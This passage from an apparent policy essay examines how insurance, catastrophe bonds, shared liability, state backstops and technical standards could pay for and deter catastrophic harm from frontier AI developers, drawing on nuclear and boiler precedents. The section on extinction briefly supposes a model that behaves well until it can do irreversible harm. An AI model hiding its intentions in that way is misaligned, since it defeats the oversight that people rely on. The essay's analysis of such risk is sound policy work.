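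Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout estimated commercial insurers could provide for a single firm. Insurers evidently have much more money than they are willing to risk on a frontier developer. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said at the time that the industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

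Developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up a captive insurer, and EconoFact describes proposals to set aside investors' money for future claims. A captive can make a developer's finances more orderly, but the developer still bears the loss. An outsider would have a reason to examine the developer's safety practices only if the captive bought reinsurance, as captives often do.

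On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. It warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

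Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later accuse them of hiding it. The warning is therefore not a forecast. But its point about expertise matters for safety as well as for compensation. Insurers that are short of money might raise more from investors, but that wouldn't help them tell a careful developer from a careless one if they don't understand frontier models.

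Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement and that insuring its directors and officers was becoming more expensive (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages without limit. These probably concern copyright and similar claims, since CSIS notes that the main developers promise to protect their business customers against those.

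For most other losses, developers' contracts put the risk on the customer. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer that has paid $100,000 over the past year can recover at most $100,000, even if a faulty answer cost it millions. This limit binds only those who agreed to it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the July attack, and a stranger injured by a customer's AI system wouldn't have one either. Developers therefore can't use contracts to avoid claims from bystanders, where Trout expected insurance to be most useful.

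### Policies made for AI

Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a standard, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system fails to meet it. A lender might insure a tool that screens mortgage applications this way, and Munich Re has covered a tool of this kind after evaluating it. As with boiler insurance, the insurer examines one machine with one job, and both sides can see whether it has failed.

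Armilla covers a wider range of failures, including false output and breaches of regulations, for up to $25 million per customer. Chaucer and Axis Capital, two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, back its policies. Testudo began selling insurance in January 2026 to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policies cover lawsuits, so Testudo is less concerned with how accurate a system is than with whether somebody sues over it.

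AIUC offers the largest of these policies, at up to $50 million. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices. AIUC requires customers to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and to undergo outside tests every quarter. Repeated tests suit a product that changes often, and they go well beyond the questionnaires that many cyber insurers relied on.

The people Trout interviewed said that insurers give special attention to policies above about $100 million, and none of these AI policies is that large. If a customer had a 2 percent chance each year of a full $50 million claim, halving that chance would save AIUC an average of $500,000 a year. That could pay for regular tests of a customer service agent, but for only a small part of the work of examining a frontier developer's internal models, monitoring and security. A $50 million policy is also a sixth of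 the cover OpenAI reportedly already had.

These policies can still affect developers indirectly. If one model caused fewer claims than another, insurers could charge less to businesses that used it, and its developer would win customers. But that would reward safety only in the products those businesses buy. A developer could earn its customers the discount with a reliable customer service model while taking serious risks with an unreleased one.

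### Does a refusal stop anyone?

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's paper, argues that for many and perhaps most American businesses, an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". This is most plausible for small companies that sell to large ones. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets sells software that uses AI to summarise patients' records, and hospitals require their suppliers to carry $5 million of liability insurance. If its insurer excludes AI, the company can't meet the hospitals' terms unless it finds a specialist policy or removes the AI from its product. A specialist insurer that demands better testing before offering cover therefore has real power over the company.

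That power comes from the hospitals, because the company could carry on without insurance if they didn't ask for it. The company might also overlook the new exclusion at renewal and carry on as before. The exclusion would then do nothing to prevent an accident, and a patient with a $5 million claim could collect at most $2 million. Allen himself warns of a growing gap between the cover businesses think they have and what they actually have. His main example of insurance stopping an activity is the Iranian oil trade, and he does not identify an American business that has given up AI because it couldn't get insurance.

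A frontier developer is in a much stronger position. When Anthropic agreed to the copyright settlement in 2025, it had raised $32 billion from investors and was due to pay some of the settlement from its own funds, as Semafor reported. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The whole settlement would take little more than 1 percent of that $131 billion.

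Suppose an insurer offered Anthropic $300 million of cover on condition that it delayed training a model. The maximum payout would be less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the quarter. If Anthropic expected the delay to cost more than the payout, it would have little financial reason to accept. A $20 billion policy would equal about 15 percent of Anthropic's cash, so the insurer would have a much better chance of influencing its decision.

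Customers are also less able to insist that a developer carry insurance, because there are only a few frontier developers. A hospital can replace a small software company more easily than that company can replace the AI model in its product. Allen reports that even large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

Directors and officers insurance might be harder for a developer to do without, because directors could decline to serve if nobody would insure them against shareholders' lawsuits. So far Anthropic has reported higher costs but no loss of this cover. Trout's survey found that insurers of directors have a poor record of preventing misconduct.

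Insurers could reduce AI developers' sales if they excluded AI from the policies of enough of the developers' customers. But a general exclusion applies to every model, so a developer can't avoid it by being more careful. The exclusion would reduce the danger only by shrinking the whole industry, and a developer with $131 billion could keep training models for some time while it waited for customers to return.

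### Allen's four remedies

A growing number of insurers are obtaining the right to refuse cover for AI without saying what a customer could do to qualify for it. In earlier industries, insurers eventually offered cover to customers who took certain precautions. Allen calls the current pattern "regulation by withdrawal" and thinks it gives the United States harsh regulation that no elected official chose.

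The description fits ordinary business insurance well, though specialist policies already offer the bargain on a small scale. It fits frontier developers less well, because they can operate without insurance. Allen worries mainly that a lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI. He contrasts the United States with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. More insurance would help businesses adopt AI faster, but it would make AI safer only if insurers could check what their customers were doing.

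Allen proposes four remedies.

His first proposal is a national database of AI incidents at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from punishment. The database would be modeled on a system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year. A new law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can make AI safe, also want compulsory reporting. The database would help insurers estimate how often common systems fail, but it would reveal less about new frontier models.

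The second remedy is a working group on exclusions, made up of state and federal officials. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, which might rule out wording as sweeping as Berkley's, and survey the cover that businesses have lost nationwide. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers to state this for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would respond to the deadline by excluding AI, but customers would at least know whether they were covered and could look for other cover if they weren't.

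Allen also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and to speed up work on the standards they would use. Insurers could then rely on expert inspections when setting prices. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and paid for Allen's research. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and that insurers would still have their own money at risk. The insurers' stake is a weak safeguard when a developer doesn't buy insurance.

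The remaining remedy is a government backstop, a state promise to cover losses above what private insurers will pay. Allen wants Congress to prepare it now but wait for better data before putting it into effect. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a market to develop much as it did for cyber risks. Allen answers that if they are right, the backstop will cost the government nothing. But even an unused backstop can change behaviour, since insurers that expect the government to pay for the largest disasters have less reason to prevent them. Allen tries to limit this by making developers and insurers pay first.

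## Covering losses too large for the insurance market

Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident. According to Trout, the largest single policies, which airlines and nuclear operators buy, pay out a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several, so Trout estimates the limit for one company at about $20 billion.

American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is what they own beyond what they expect to owe. The surplus also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Trout estimates that it supports policies with $30 trillion to $45 trillion of total coverage, so insurers depend on most customers not claiming at once.

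Suppose an AI system shuts down power grids and causes $100 billion of damage, a little less than the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina. A liable developer with $50 billion of assets and the full $20 billion of cover could pay victims $70 billion, leaving $30 billion unpaid. With the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, almost $50 billion would go unpaid. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The developer's $70 billion would pay for less than 0.5% of that.

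Victims' own insurance might not help much. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Why insurers won't offer more

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, AI models change within months, and one failure could produce claims from many customers at once. If a power grid failed, factories, hospitals and shops would all claim in the same week, so insuring many industries would give an insurer little protection.

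Insurers have withdrawn from this kind of risk before. Until the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged much more to cover it. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

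Insurers told Trout that a few might sell a frontier developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Trout expects that no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from the industry.

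The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts for one accident at a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's liability insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
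| Anything above | Congress decides | No amount or source of money in the law |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If an accident used up the whole second layer, the owners would take almost seven years to pay for it.

In return for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Victims don't have to work out whether the owner, the builder or a parts supplier was at fault.

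The system has paid quickly on a small scale. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has used up the first layer.

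A disaster like the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 would exceed all the layers. The Fukushima disaster released radiation from three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American reactor owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

Two specialist insurers cover the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, provides the first layer of liability cover. Its engineers inspect each site, and it charges more for those they rate poorly. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the electricity companies' mutual, pays for damage to the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring at least $1.06 billion of cover per site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only NEIL sells this cover.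 NEIL also uses nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses, as Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* describes.

### Inspection by other operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO's teams visit each plant to assess its staff, equipment, procedures and management, and then brief the company's chief executive in front of the other managers. By 2010 INPO had made more than 1,200 such visits.

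At a private annual meeting, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed chief executives the grades of one another's plants, from one for the best to five for the worst. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

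INPO learned that it had to keep its findings confidential. At first it sent its evaluations to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said this led to franker discussions.

Taylor and Wolak's main example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly found that the managers weren't enforcing proper standards, but letters and meetings achieved little. It then set up a panel of industry figures, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and safety improved.

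The government had a larger part in this than Taylor and Wolak suggest. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The senior managers left the following year. The plant had kept running despite INPO's warnings, and the company had a much stronger reason to heed them once it needed the commission's permission to restart.

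### Did reactors become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. They produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less likely, and this improvement accelerated after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them.

Judging by their premiums, insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, according to a 1981 study that Trout cites. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years, but a later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. At the insurers' rate, about 100 reactors running for 45 years would have had roughly 11 such accidents. The United States has had none since Three Mile Island, so either reactors became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the danger.

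It is much harder to say what made the plants safer. Taylor and Wolak give INPO a large share of the credit, but they also mention changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shared safety research, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded reliability. These changes overlapped, and every American plant was subject to both INPO and the regulator, so researchers cannot compare them with similar plants overseen by only one of the two.

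The regulator employed about 4,000 people and could close a plant, while INPO could only pressure the plant's owner. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a great success as a complement to government, "not a substitute" for it. The American record supports that view, since it includes no case of peer inspection without a strong regulator.

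The evidence for the insurers' influence is weaker. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers' ratings of plants agree with the regulator's reports and INPO's safety index. This suggests insurers can recognise a safe plant, but not that they made it safe. The average site paid $1.5 million for its liability insurance in 2025, and a large reactor sells several hundred million dollars of electricity a year, so a surcharge for poor safety wouldn't cost its owner much.

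The nuclear companies that created INPO had more reason to fear that another accident would lead the public to reject nuclear power altogether than to fear having to help pay for it. One chief executive told the others at the time that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee". Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, suggests that the companies created INPO partly because each might have to pay for another's accident, but in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor.

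### Is limited liability a subsidy?

Critics regard the Price-Anderson Act as a subsidy because the public bears the cost of any damage above the Act's liability limit. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) adds that because owners share the cost equally, they have no financial reason to consider the particular dangers of their own plants, such as a nearby earthquake fault. In a $16 billion accident, every owner, including the one at fault, would pay about $166 million per reactor towards the shared layer.

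That criticism is right about liability to the public, but the owner would also lose a valuable reactor and the income from it. The limit doesn't always leave victims worse off. If a company with $5 billion of assets caused a $16 billion accident under ordinary law, it would go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid. Under the Act, victims could collect nearly everything, though the company at fault would have less reason to worry about paying for the damage.

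A temporary limit on liability can also become permanent. Congress meant the original Price-Anderson Act to last ten years (Legal Planet, *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act*, 2011), but it has kept renewing the law, most recently until the end of 2065.

### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

Trout wants the government to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for certain catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more. The policy couldn't exclude damage to critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would have to be financially strong and couldn't be the developer's own captive insurer.

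Trout expects no ordinary insurer to offer such a policy, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, and developers could lend it engineers to examine one another's systems. If developers refused to form one, the government would make insurers form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which would probably charge more. Either organisation would pay after a developer became liable for one of the named catastrophes.

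Trout contrasts this with a mandate that requires many AI companies to buy $100 million policies against all kinds of harm. Insurers would then spread their attention over many small accidents and exclude catastrophes from coverage. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

A $2 billion policy would pay only 2 percent of a $100 billion loss, so its main purpose is prevention. Halving a 2 percent yearly chance of a full payout would save the insurer an average of $20 million a year, enough to pay for serious inspection. Compulsory cover would also remove one reason for insurers to hold back on safety, because a developer couldn't cancel its policy once its systems became safer. Trout thinks a much larger policy might not make developers much more careful, since they would probably take similar precautions against a $2 billion accident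 and a far worse one.

### Bonds that pay for a disaster

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil suggest raising money from investors. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund, which keeps it in safe assets, and receive high interest in return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, nobody has to collect it from a bankrupt company.

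An AI developer would pay the interest. Part of the rate would depend on a new safety index, so a developer with a poor score would pay more. Independent auditors would base the score on the developer's tests, safeguards and management.

Reti and Weil discuss several triggers for a bond's payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might not cause a catastrophe. Bonds could also pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry reach a set total. That would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest that early bonds might set money aside after a measurable failure and pay it out once a court confirmed liability.

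Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand 10 to 14 percent interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion loss. The initial price is also too low to influence a frontier developer. Anthropic took in $10 million in revenue about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so even doubling its payment for poor safety would hardly matter.

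### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from American state funds that make other insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. For example, if the damage came to $100 billion and the developer at fault could pay $70 billion from its assets and insurance, its rivals would share the remaining $30 billion.

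Each rival's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. A developer with a quarter of the rivals' combined risk would owe $7.5 billion, so it would have a reason to become safer and to watch the others. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, accept outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

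The simplest trigger for making rival developers pay is the bankruptcy of the developer at fault, because that company then loses everything before anyone else has to contribute. Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful one buy its technology. The law could instead make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed amount, and treat their payments as loans that the developer at fault had to repay.

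For frontier AI, Friedman's formula measures a developer's size more than how careful it is, and the revenue figure leaves out the developer's internal use of its models. Friedman warns that a rule based on model size can become outdated when smaller models become dangerous, and the formula could become outdated in the same way.

### The state as insurer

Gregory Allen's proposed government backstop is mainly a way to keep insurance available. Trout instead proposes that the government charge each developer a premium based on how dangerous its work is. The premiums would work like a tax on risk and could pay for safety research.

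If a developer had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of uninsured damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. Halving that chance would save the developer $500 million a year. A flat fee wouldn't reward the developer for reducing the risk. The US fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout thinks funds of this kind create the worst moral hazard and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

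The Department of Energy already pays for all the liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The threat of damages therefore can't make these contractors careful, but the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowingly doing so. A government backstop for AI developers would need similar penalties if it were free.

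### Putting a cost on imagined disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose asking insurers to estimate what various AI disasters would cost. They take the idea from the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any loss. If an attack is very large, the government pays most of the rest, and often has to recover the money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

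Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the exact location of the crash and how long the cloud service stays down. Each insurer works out its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. An earlier exercise involving nuclear power plants produced an estimate of more than $240 billion.

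The Treasury's programme has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017, and at least 90 percent of those required to respond do so. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's programme in 2017. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the Treasury's programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could show governments and insurers where the largest losses would fall and suggest precautions they could take immediately.

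The exercise would work best for familiar kinds of damage, such as a failed power grid, because insurers can estimate the cost whether or not AI caused it. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others, which would make the cost much harder to estimate.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who inspects | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | A mutual or a pool of insurers | Liability for a named catastrophe |
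| Reti and Weil's bonds | Investors, in return for interest from developers | Independent auditors | A court award, a measurable event or total industry losses |
| Friedman's shared liability | The developer at fault, then its rivals | Rivals and any auditors they hire | Bankruptcy or damages above a fixed amount |
| State insurance with premiums based on risk | Developers through premiums, then taxpayers | A government agency or its experts | Losses above private cover |
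| Carpenter and colleagues' exercise | The government and insurers, for the cost of the study | Nobody | No payment |

### Can anyone price the danger?

A fair premium depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates for AI vary enormously. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year. If investors expected to lose 8 percent a year and wanted their return to rise in proportion, they would demand interest of 40 to 56 percent, and the same $50 million would support a fund of only about $90 million to $125 million. Reti and Weil reply that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would itself be a warning. But investors might stay away only because they disliked a risk they didn't understand, or one likely to cause losses just as their technology shares collapsed.

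Carpenter and colleagues' exercise would help in setting a premium by estimating what a disaster would cost, but the premium also depends on how likely the disaster is. For a $240 billion disaster, a fair premium would be $240 million a year if the annual chance were one in 1,000, but $2.4 million if it were one in 100,000.

Trout's best answer is that insurers don't need an exact price to demand precautions. A mutual could refuse to cover a developer that tested dangerous models on computers with internet access, whatever it thought the chance of an accident was. Trout adds that a government agency would also find the risk hard to judge, and that nuclear insurers once judged nuclear risk better than government experts did. But as Reddy notes, nuclear insurers had the advantage that reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited how a reactor could fail.

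Friedman's proposal needs the least information in advance because its formula only has to compare developers with one another. But courts would still have to decide which developer caused the disaster, and Friedman accepts that rivals will have little to fear if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

The risk of mispricing is greatest for state insurance, because it covers the largest and least familiar losses and has no competitors whose prices would reveal an error. A government under pressure from developers could charge too little for years before a disaster exposed the mistake.

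### Would rivals police one another?

INPO's members had little to gain from one another's failures. Most were local monopolies with regulated prices, so if one company's reactor closed, its neighbours couldn't easily take its customers. Taylor and Wolak also point out that under regulated prices, owners could make little extra profit by running a plant dangerously. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and one that releases a model first may gain a great deal.

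AI developers may not share the nuclear companies' fear of losing the whole industry either. Electricity customers had alternatives to nuclear power, so governments could shut the industry down. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms had less reason to restrain one another because society regarded finance as essential. The more that businesses and governments depend on AI, the less reason its developers, like banks, will have to restrain one another.

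Friedman's plan would give developers a stronger financial reason to watch one another than nuclear companies have. The owner of one reactor pays about 1 percent of the shared layer after an accident. If five equally risky developers shared liability and one had an accident, the other four would each pay a quarter of the remaining bill. But developers would have to show competitors an unfinished product that may be worth billions. Large American law firms, which also compete but insure themselves through mutuals, don't have to do that.

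Developers might also misuse the power to inspect each other. The largest could agree on standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, or agree not to inspect each other too closely. Friedman wants to exempt cooperation on safety from competition law, but the exemption could make such deals easier to hide. INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, but settled for a board of nuclear executives because companies might not have accepted outsiders.

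A pool of insurers with its own engineers avoids most of these problems. Audits for bond investors do too, if the developer can't choose a lenient auditor. Trout prefers a mutual insurer because developers know the most about their own systems, but they would then govern the insurer that inspects them. A mutual would be more credible if a regulator could see its findings and stop a dangerous project, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

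### Extinction has no payout

No fund can compensate anyone after human extinction, and the price of coverage wouldn't reflect that risk either. Bond investors would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond, so they have no reason to charge extra for the risk. An insurer wouldn't have to pay any claims, and a developer's rivals wouldn't have to share any bill. If a model had a small chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a larger chance of killing everyone, investors and insurers would charge only for the risk of the accident, and rivals would worry only about having to help pay for it.

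The bonds' supporters share Trout's view that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the chance of extinction. Those precautions wouldn't help against a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, because it might never cause the smaller accidents that insurers pay for.

Only the state could charge developers for the risk of human extinction, because it can collect a premium without expecting to pay a claim. Suppose a project had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 340 million Americans, and the government valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use to assess safety rules. A premium covering the expected loss would be $340 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A government that believed the estimate would have to charge far less than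 that or, in effect, forbid the project.

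## Standards bodies and how their rules come to bind

An insurer that covers only careful developers, or a judge who orders a developer to test its models safely, needs a precise description of careful testing. Technical standards provide such descriptions.

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. A member proposes a subject and the others vote on whether to take it up. A group of experts writes a draft, a committee comments on it, and the members vote on a revised text. To pass the main vote, the text needs approval from at least two-thirds of the members taking part in the work, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The process usually takes about three years.

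The national bodies choose the experts, but the experts' employers usually pay for their time, so companies with money at stake can send more people than universities or consumer groups. Accredited American standards bodies try to limit this imbalance. On a committee that writes safety standards, no single interest group, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats.

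### How a voluntary standard gains force

A government can write a standard into law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they take account of national and international standards, but it doesn't name a standard they have to meet.

Courts can use a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that ignored a well-known standard would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful, but following one doesn't guarantee a win. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't provide radios either, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

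Insurers can require companies to meet a standard, and sometimes they pay to have one written. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for or advise AIUC, recount how insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electricity, write standards and certify products. They argue that insurers already require safeguards from small AI companies that need cover to win large contracts.

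Customers can also spread a practice without any insurer or committee. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect business customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar protection, Trout and colleagues report. Customers had reason to want that promise because they would otherwise have had to pay the claims themselves, but they have much less reason to ask how a developer guards an unreleased model.

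### The boiler code

Massachusetts adopted legal rules for boilers in 1907, after the Brockton explosion of 1905 and another at a factory in nearby Lynn. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers might now have to build different boilers for different states, so they had a reason to want one national code.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code. Its members included boiler and steel manufacturers, professors and an insurance engineer. They circulated drafts, held hearings in 1914 and revised the code in response to objections. ASME approved it in early 1915, though engineers call it the 1914 edition.

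At the centre of the code was a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could run:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness of the plate × efficiency of the joint) ÷ (radius of the boiler × 5)

The joint's efficiency is its strength compared with that of solid plate. The 5 is a safety factor that limits a boiler to a fifth of the pressure expected to burst it. For a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel that can withstand 55,000 pounds per square inch, with joints 80 percent as strong as the plate, the formula allows about 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector could measure or look up every number in the formula, so two inspectors would get the same answer.

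ASME couldn't make anyone obey the code. Manufacturers campaigned for states to adopt it, and most states eventually did. In 1919 state inspectors founded a national board so that a boiler inspected and stamped in one state would be accepted in others.

Boiler explosions became much rarer, but it is hard to say how much the code contributed. A commonly quoted count lists 3,612 American explosions between 1895 and 1905, about one a day. Another gives a higher rate, 1,300 to 1,400 a year by 1910, probably because it includes less serious failures. By the middle of the century explosions were rare, even though boilers ran at much higher pressures. But over the same period steel also improved, insurers inspected more boilers, and many factories replaced their own steam engines with electricity from power stations.

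### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on standards. It imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but describes them in general terms. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to make these duties specific enough for a company to check whether it has met them.

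Once the European Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove in some other way that it meets those duties.

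In May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their usual procedures in the hope of finishing the main standards by late 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. Politicians also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies. The resulting law postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as lifts, to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of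 high-risk systems and that the changes mostly bought the EU time.

A law that depends on a committee's work can therefore be delayed when the committee is late. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, but it would then need the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from them.

### The code for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules mostly concern how people use AI. Separate duties apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, including the frontier developers. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that these duties began in August 2025 and that the EU kept August 2026 as the date when its AI Office could start enforcing them.

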